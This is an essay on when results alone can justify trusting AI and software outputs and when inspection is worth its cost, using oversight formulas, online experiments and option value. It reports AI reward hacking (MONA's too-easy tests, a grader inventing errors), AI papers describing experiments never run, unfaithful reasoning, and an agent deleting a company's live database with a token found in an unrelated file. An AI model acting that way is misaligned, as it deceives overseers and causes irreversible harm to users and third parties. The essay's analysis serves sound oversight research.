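The Fields medallist William Thurston thought that mathematicians mainly want understanding from each other. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he discussed the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston believed that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to know why it was true.

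Thurston had seen in his own career that proofs can hurt a field when they don't spread understanding. Early on he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was close to finishing it. He concluded that he had given them answers when they needed his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining his ideas, and that field grew.

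Tao has a similar worry about AI. At Stanford he called for "proof digestion", which means simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to earlier and later research. In his Caltech lecture he compared open problems to lighthouses that guide people exploring a landscape. If AI takes everybody straight to the lighthouse, nobody learns about the land around it. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, twenty-eight Fields medallists raised the same concern in a statement after OpenAI's result on fluid flow, and more than 8,000 researchers have endorsed it. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the problem, told the newspaper that the AI's 166-page paper was "a bit of a Frankenstein" and far from clear.

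The objector can accept all this and reply that understanding is a separate benefit that adds nothing to the justification. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from AI, but that doesn't make the hypothesis any less proved. Anyone who wants to understand it can ask for an explanation separately, and researchers are already trying to turn Alpöge's code into something shorter that specialists can follow.

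I think this reply is correct about what makes the theorem certain.

The reply applies much less to later theorems. Thurston's results on foliations stayed true when people left the field, but the field lost whatever those people would have proved next. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would complete a dictionary between different branches of mathematics if people understood it. This argument for understanding proofs was stronger in 1994, when only people could prove the next theorem. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results without anybody having to understand the earlier ones first.

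### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

Most answers come without a formal proof, and it is much less clear that getting one of these right makes the reasoning irrelevant. AI developers face this question whenever they train a model to solve problems. They can reward the model for a right final answer (*outcome supervision*) or for each sound step (*process supervision*). Outcome supervision takes less work, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, while a person or another model has to read the steps.

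How much a right answer reveals about the reasoning depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose a share *v* of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and always get the right answer, and the rest hit the right answer with probability *g*. The share of right answers that rest on unsound reasoning is then

$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v+(1-v)\,g}$$

| Attempts with sound reasoning (*v*) | Chance of being right by luck (*g*) | Right answers with unsound reasoning |
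|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% |

On hard questions, even a small chance of a lucky hit can make a right answer poor evidence of good reasoning.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often correct answers to school maths word problems came from faulty reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the best earlier method had made a reasoning mistake 14.0% of the time. With feedback on the steps, they cut this to 3.4%. Yet outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on final answers, got about as many answers right as process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, and it needed less labelling. An objector who wants only the answers could reasonably choose outcome supervision, but it would be a poor choice for a teacher who plans to show the solutions to children.

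These models were tiny by today's standards, but developers met the same problem again with much better ones. In early 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, to models that did very well in contests with numerical answers. The models they first tested averaged less than 5% of the marks. Within months, AI systems were writing proofs at gold-medal level.

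In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek explained why it had changed its training method. Rewarding final answers had brought models close to perfect scores in some contests, but a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and a proof has no final number to check. DeepSeek therefore trained one model to grade proofs and another to write proofs that would satisfy the grader. The grader developed the same fault, because it could earn full reward by giving a proof the right mark while inventing errors to justify it. DeepSeek had to add a further check on whether the errors were real. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult university contest.

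Reading a model's steps shows whether the written argument is valid, but not always how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. This hardly matters for a proof, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, but it matters a lot to someone who reads the reasoning to predict what the model will do next time.

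### Judging a step before the result is in

In process supervision, an overseer could judge a step by waiting to see what it leads to, or decide beforehand whether it looks sensible. A pragmatist would wait, but experiments by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that waiting can make the results worse.

In one experiment in *MONA* (2025), a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned a two-step form of reward hacking in which it wrote tests that were too easy, so its score went up even as its programs got worse.

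Farquhar and colleagues then stopped the final score from influencing how the model learned to write tests. They based the reward for that step only on an overseer's opinion, formed at the time, of how useful the tests would be. Making the tests easier no longer raised the reward, and the model did not learn to do it. The overseer still considered consequences but had to predict them, much as Dewey described people rehearsing an action in imagination before taking it.

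A model trained this way will tend to miss good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance, and a poor overseer will teach it poor habits. The experiments were also small. Farquhar and colleagues judged their own method by its results, as a pragmatist would, by counting how many programs were actually correct. But they could do that only because they had a measure of correctness that the model had not been trained to satisfy.

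### Bad reasoning behind good results in 2026

Most recent evidence concerns longer tasks, where a result can look right even when the work behind it is faulty or missing. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems in theoretical physics, starts from the view that a matching number does not show that an argument is valid. It still finds failures, including missing arguments and algebra mistakes.

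Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open research problems and asked for a paper on each. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a research integrity check, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. In most cases the system described work it never did. Some papers contained figures that did not match the system's own logs. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced 11 of the 21 clean papers.

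The exact count is uncertain because Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The type of fault still matters, though. Someone who saw only a table of results could not tell that the experiment behind it never happened, and would probably find out only after building on the result. Comparing the paper with the logs shows this immediately.

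### When the answer key is wrong

Comparing answers can also make good reasoning look bad. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It graded only the final answers, which were numbers that were hard to guess. This means *g* in the formula above was close to zero, so a right answer was strong evidence that the agent had done the calculation properly.

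Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers gave it the human solutions to the others and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's response attributed the mistakes to the human solutions, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The experts rechecked their work and corrected the subtle errors they found. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and the remaining problem was something of a trick question.

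If the researchers had compared only the answers, they would have recorded each disagreement as a failure by Astra. But when two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and comparing them doesn't reveal which. If Claude Opus 5.5 had independently reached the same unguessable number as Astra, coincidence would have been very unlikely, and the researchers would have had good reason to suspect the answer key. Even so, two models trained on the same literature can share a mistake, so an expert would still have had to find the error in the derivation.

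If Astra and the human expert had made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. Their numbers would have matched, and nobody would have had a reason to look at the problem again.

Faulty answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that only 12 of 250 were genuine physics errors by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions and bad grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, an equal quantity.

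On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that one model had failed on every attempt. This was a sensible way to save the experts' time, but it could reveal only marks that the model had unfairly lost, not right answers with bad reasoning.

Reading a model's work can also change what people expect from it. In TheoPhysEval, GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access and 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues traced most of the difference to a set of linked problems, where the model made a sign error early on and carried it through the rest. This is a reason to check the model's signs, but it gives little reason to switch off its web search, as someone who saw only the scores might do.

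AI can do some of this reading too. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval. He now has Astra check one of his old papers each day for mistakes he missed, and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

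## When are fast feedback and reversibility enough?

A mistake in one of Karch's old papers can wait for Astra to find it. Nobody is likely to come to harm in the meantime, and he can publish a correction. People who make products like that can reasonably skip the inspection beforehand and fix faults as they turn up. They can do so safely when:

- somebody can see a failure when it happens;
- it happens soon after people start using the product;
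- they can trace it to its cause;
- undoing it is cheap;
- the worst possible loss is one they can afford;
- anyone it harms can report it.

If feedback is slow or failures can't be reversed, a product can build up an excellent record while doing damage, or its first failure can cost more than years of inspections would have.

### Feedback that people can learn from

An expert's hunch is also an unexplained output, and psychologists know a fair amount about when to trust one. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition misled people, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions were superb. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in 2009, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that a hunch deserves trust if the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen and the person has had a proper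 chance to learn them through practice with good feedback, and that the expert's own confidence is a poor guide.

Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. A hospital could sensibly act on their warnings, because an infected baby soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse who was often wrong would find out. Asking for the reasons was still worthwhile. Researchers who questioned the nurses about particular cases found warning signs that weren't in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults, and used them to train new nurses.

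People who forecast politics years ahead get much less help from experience. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Admissions officers get feedback mainly on the students they admit, and the college never hears about the applicants it wrongly rejected who do well elsewhere.

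Even good feedback is useless if nobody acts on it. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he went on feeling that he understood each candidate.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from fast, visible feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked", and gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who kept correctly predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. Anyone who counted his successes would have thought him a brilliant diagnostician. To discover that he was causing the infections, somebody had to watch how he made the diagnosis, or ask him to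 write down his predictions without touching anybody.

In later work, Hogarth and his colleagues described a kind environment as one where the cases people learn from match the cases they will face. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) applies the idea to large computer systems and urges engineers to build kind ones. This is good advice because feedback depends partly on design. Although nobody can make politics predictable, a company can monitor its software or answer the phone when customers complain.

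AI developers often train models by rewarding attempts that work, so they have a similar list of conditions. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) names five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and people can rank one solution above another. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven others has all five. A diet of only bison and broccoli is quick to propose but fails on speed because testing it takes years.

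None of the five properties concerns whether mistakes can be undone. That hardly matters in training, where a model can pack hexagons badly a million times without harming anyone, but it makes the list incomplete for someone deciding what to release. For that decision, Wei is also too optimistic in saying that any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram is working. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger can break in, and Zhao and colleagues found that most of their best agent's working programs had a security hole.

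### What reversibility is worth

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, thought people had put too much faith in prediction. In 1980 he described the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that it is hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everybody knows about the pollution, but changing the car is slow and expensive.

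Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By this he meant that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage while it lasts, and that they can soon repair the damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also wanted people to keep several technical options available so that they don't depend on any one of them. A system of many small units is easier to change than a system of a few very large ones with specialised, expensive equipment.

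Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out what monitoring exhaust fumes would cost, or known that it would be worth the money. A developer who has no idea how often mistakes will happen or how bad they will be can't tell whether a more flexible design is worth its price. When the need is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible design may be better.

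Croy is right that Collingridge's advice can't replace prediction altogether, but very rough predictions are often enough. Even without foreseeing how its invoice script might fail, the building supplies company can tell that keeping the original invoices for a year costs almost nothing.

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land now or later, when nobody could reverse the development and its future benefits were uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Write *B* for the benefit of development in the second period, compared with leaving the land alone. An owner who waits will learn *B* and develop only if it is positive. An owner who settles the matter today has to go by the average. The difference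 between what the two can expect from the second period is the *option value*:

$$E[\max(B,0)] - \max(E[B],0)$$

It is never negative. Suppose draining a marsh would earn its owner $1 million this decade. In the next decade, drained land will be either $10 million better than a marsh or $8 million worse, with equal chances.

| Choice | Expected gain over both decades |
|---|---|
| Drain now, with no way back | $2 million |
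| Wait, and drain later only if it pays | $5 million |
| Drain now, with a free way to restore the marsh | $6 million |

Draining permanently is profitable on average, but waiting is worth more than twice as much because the owner avoids the bad outcome. The option value is $4 million, which is the $5 million minus the $1 million that the second decade is worth on average. If restoring the marsh were free, draining it at once would be the best choice. The odds and payoffs are the same in every row, so reversibility alone can make it better to go ahead than to wait.

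As the OECD notes, the argument for waiting requires a chance to learn something in the meantime, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. That assumption often doesn't hold for products. Nobody learns how well a drug works while it stays in a cupboard, so waiting alone gains nothing. Somebody has to try it on a small scale or examine it, and examining it matters most where even a small trial could do permanent harm.

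### Releasing software in stages

Large websites come close to meeting all six conditions. A developer gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users while the others keep the old one, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the new version. If errors or complaints rise, the developer switches everybody back (a *rollback*). Otherwise, the developer gives the new version to more users. Microsoft starts with a small experiment on its search engine and then extends it to about 10% of users, according to Bing's blog (2013).

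Suppose a faulty new version would lose an online shop $10,000 an hour if every customer had it, and the staff need half an hour to notice. Releasing it to everybody costs $5,000, while releasing it to 1% of customers costs $50. However, rare faults take longer to show up when fewer customers have the new version.

For many changes, people learn far more from an experiment than from thinking hard beforehand. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were supposed to improve. Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, and about one in ten led to a change in the business. The people who proposed these ideas presumably had reasons for them, but those reasons often didn't predict the results.

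A Microsoft team compared six designs for the home-search box on a property website. The best raised revenue by almost 10%, and the site could adopt it without any theory of why visitors preferred it. If it had stopped working, the team could have put the old box back. The pragmatist objection is correct about choices like this one.

### When the figures improve for the wrong reason

During another experiment, a bug in Bing gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted to increase both its share of queries and its revenue, so the bug counted as a success by their own measures.

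Kohavi and colleagues explain that users who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and that the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing could have undone the fault at any time, but nobody had a reason to do so from the figures alone. Someone who read the search results would have seen immediately that they were bad.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries in a month into three parts:

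$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of searching that ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. If 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month and search twice in each, they make 20,000 queries. Bad results might raise that to 2.2 searches a session, for a total of 22,000 queries. But if the users then tire of the search engine and have only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17,600.

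Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main measure, since satisfied people come back. They chose it by working out why people search, and they say that nobody can choose a good short-term measure without understanding the business. They also assume that better results will attract new users, but an experiment can't test this because its design fixes the number of users in each group.

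Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes an automatic alert at Bing that goes off when an experiment shows a suspiciously large rise in revenue. The cause is usually a serious fault, such as billing advertisers twice or showing a page containing only advertisements. But when the alert went off a few hours into a test of a new title layout for advertisements, the gain was real. The layout raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without much harm to users' experience. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

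Google had a slower version of this problem. Showing more ads on a search page raises revenue at once, but the extra ads are worse on average, and users gradually learn to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness. If a site shows 20% more ads and its users eventually click on each one 20% less often, it ends up with 4% fewer clicks than before. A two-week test would measure almost all of the gain and very little of the loss.

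Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured the loss in *Focusing on the Long-term*. They showed two groups of users different numbers of advertisements for a long time, then showed both groups the same number. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learnt in the first period. Showing fewer advertisements earned Google less at first but more in the long run. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, reports that Google halved the advertising on mobile devices as a result.

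No user would have reported this failure, because people don't tell a company when they start to overlook its ads. Learning the cause helped Google detect the failure sooner. The main influence on ads blindness was quality, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were. According to *Focus on the Long-Term*, knowing this let the researchers build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures.

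Rolling back software also doesn't undo its effects on the people who used it. Kohavi and colleagues repeatedly found experiments that appeared to affect unrelated things, and many of these effects vanished when they reran the experiments. They attributed this to carryover, in which users who have been through one experiment may behave differently in the next.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

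On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test copy of the system, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

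Most of the conditions for doing without inspection were in place. Crane noticed the failure, knew what had caused it and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. None of this helped, because the harm was complete before anybody could react and Crane couldn't undo it. His newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also reports. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

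Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion turned out to be reversible, but for more than thirty hours nobody could tell Crane whether it was, and the recovery came too late to help the rental companies on Saturday.

Railway originally gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer sent the same command and lost the wrong volume. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). That customer mentions no AI agent, so a person can make the same mistake. After the PocketOS deletion,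 Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every method of deletion.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to its action. A person who read the command before it ran could have asked which system the volume belonged to. PocketOS needed that kind of inspection, which did not require anyone to understand how the agent worked.

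Other losses seem to have been more lasting. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of editing. Dewey's advice to rehearse irreversible acts in imagination first applies well to a delete command.

### When is an inspection worth its cost?

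The conditions come in degrees, so it helps to combine them in one calculation. Suppose an output has a chance *p* of containing a fault. The fault does harm *h* per hour or day for as long as nobody notices it, which is the feedback delay *T*. Reversing it, together with any damage that remains, costs *R*. Without an inspection, the expected loss is

$$p(hT + R)$$

An inspection costs *c* and catches a share *s* of faults before they do any harm. The expected cost is then *c* plus the loss from the faults it misses:

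$$c + (1-s)\,p(hT + R)$$

Inspecting first is the cheaper choice if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

$$c < s \times p \times (hT + R)$$

Here is the rule applied to a new web page layout and to a change in a company's payment ledger software. The figures are invented.

| | Page layout | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults an inspection catches (*s*) | 60% | 60% |
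| Chance of a fault (*p*) | 20% | 2% |
| Harm while it lasts (*h*) | $100 an hour | $5,000 a day |
| Feedback delay (*T*) | half an hour | 60 days |
| Reversal and lasting damage (*R*) | $50 | $200,000 |
| Most that an inspection is worth | $12 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the inspection (*c*) | $200 | $2,000 |
| Inspect first? | No | Yes |

The ledger is worth inspecting even though it is ten times less likely than the layout to contain a fault. The layout isn't worth inspecting even if it is certain to have a fault, because an inspection with a 60% chance of catching a $100 fault saves only $60 on average, which is less than the inspection costs.

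Faster feedback alone would not justify skipping the ledger's inspection. If the company learnt of faults in one day instead of 60, the inspection would still be worth $2,460, more than the $2,000 it costs. If the company also held every payment for a day before sending it, and so reduced *R* to $20,000, the inspection would be worth only $300, and the company could skip it.

Railway's delay on deletions works in the same way. Suppose a developer needs two minutes, or about $3 of working time, to read a delete command, and would catch nine mistakes out of ten. If one command in 1,000 is a mistake and each mistake costs $50,000, reading each command saves $45 on average. If an undo button cuts the cost of a mistake to $1,000, reading saves only 90 cents, less than the $3 it costs, and the developer can reasonably let the agent run the command unread. This reasoning holds only if people notice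 the mistake while they can still undo it. A company that deletes its old tax records may not miss them until an audit two years later, long after a 48-hour delay has ended.

The cost *c* should include the benefits people lose while they wait. Those are far larger for Prasad's cancer patients than for a healthy person who wants a preventive pill.

### Where the rule breaks down

Some losses have no upper limit that anyone can state. If *R* is unlimited, the rule always justifies another inspection, however small the chance of a fault. People who face such a loss have to decide how small a chance they will accept, or find a way to use the product on a scale where the damage has a limit.

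Averages can also mislead when the loss is limited but ruinous. A company with $400,000 in the bank can't treat a 2% chance of losing $500,000 like a $10,000 bill, because the loss would close the company and leave no later good years to offset it. The company should be willing to pay more than $6,000 to inspect its ledger.

Copying also raises the value of an inspection. Inspecting the page layout is worth up to $12 for one website. If an AI tool puts the same layout on 1,000 websites, one inspection protects them all and is worth up to $12,000. Each website's owner still has only $12 at stake and will sensibly skip the review, so it falls to the company that supplies the tool. When feedback is slow, the tool also makes more copies before the first complaint arrives, in proportion to *r* × *L*.

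The supplier may not want the job, because the person who benefits from skipping an inspection is often not the one harmed. Rental companies that had never dealt with Cursor or Railway spent their Saturday doing emergency paperwork. The rule gives the right answer only if *h* and *R* include losses like theirs and the people who suffer them can report them.

Croy's objection to Collingridge applies again when nobody knows *p* or *T*. It doesn't affect the decision about the page layout, where even a certain fault wouldn't justify the review. For the ledger, the inspection is worth doing if the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 150. A company could use the rule of three to show that the chance is lower, but it would need a record of about 450 similar changes without a fault, all at least 60 days old. Without that record, it has to base its estimate on something else, and reading part of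 the program is an obvious way to start.

A clean record helps little in estimating *T*, because it leaves out faults that haven't had time to appear. An hour spent inspecting the program might show that a certain kind of error comes to light only at the year-end audit. The company would then know that two months without a reported problem are weak evidence that the program works.

### Checking a sample

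Inspecting a few outputs can show whether the rest are worth inspecting. Suppose an AI has written 1,000 product descriptions for a shop. Reading one costs $2, and catching an error before publication saves $20. Reading them all is worthwhile if readers would catch an error in more than one description in ten.

The shop can find out by having someone read 50 chosen at random, for $100. If the reader finds one error, the other 950 probably contain about 19 that a reader would catch, and it isn't worth spending $1,900 to save $380. If the reader finds 15, there are probably about 285 more, and spending $1,900 saves $5,700. With four or five errors in the sample, the shop should read more before it decides. The share of descriptions in which a reader finds an error is *s* × *p*, so the shop doesn't need to estimate *s* and *p* separately.

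Sampling suits products whose faults are small and add up. It is a poor defence against a single disaster, since someone who reads a random 5% of an agent's commands will miss the disastrous one 19 times out of 20. For an agent like Crane's, it would be better to read every command that deletes live data and a sample of the others.

Another middle course is to record what a later inspector would need. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, observes that people won't bother with a proof that is more trouble than the mistake it would prevent, and that some requirements are poorly suited to proof, such as a requirement that a warning be prominent. Matsakis has an AI agent judge whether the program meets such a requirement and write a file that lists the inputs it examined and explains its verdict. An automatic test confirms that the file exists and that its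 list of inputs is accurate. If one of the inputs changes, the test fails and the agent has to reassess the requirement.

No automatic test checks the agent's reasons, and an agent that has misjudged the requirement may defend its mistake persuasively. But the file of reasons is easy to keep, and a better agent or a worried engineer can return to it later. Keeping it has the kind of value that Arrow and Fisher found in leaving a marsh undrained, because the reasons may be impossible to recover once discarded.

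### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer who has tested a sample of belt buckles needs only fairly modest evidence to accept that the whole batch is sound, but someone who says that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient needs to be much surer.

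A little arithmetic shows how much surer. If acting on a hypothesis gains *G* when it is true and loses *L* when it is false, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that it is true is above

$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

The probability of success has to be above 50% if the loss equals the gain, and above 99.9% if the loss is 999 times the gain.

Rudner concluded that scientists can't avoid value judgements in their work as scientists, which contradicts the value-free ideal that Hullman criticizes. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it, since a scientist often can't know what those people will use the result for. Rudner had expected this answer and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability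 is right, which also requires a value judgement.

He has a point, but Jeffrey's advice is more useful for a product with many users. A buckle maker and a hospital can use the same figure and set their own standards, though both philosophers would expect the hospital's to be higher.

Neither of them requires the extra evidence to come from inspection. Someone who judges products only by results can agree with Rudner and ask for a longer trial. This works well for buckles, because the manufacturer can pull on a few hundred more and throw away any that break. If the drug contains a lethal amount of poison, a longer trial means more deaths, so a chemist should analyse the batch before anybody swallows it.
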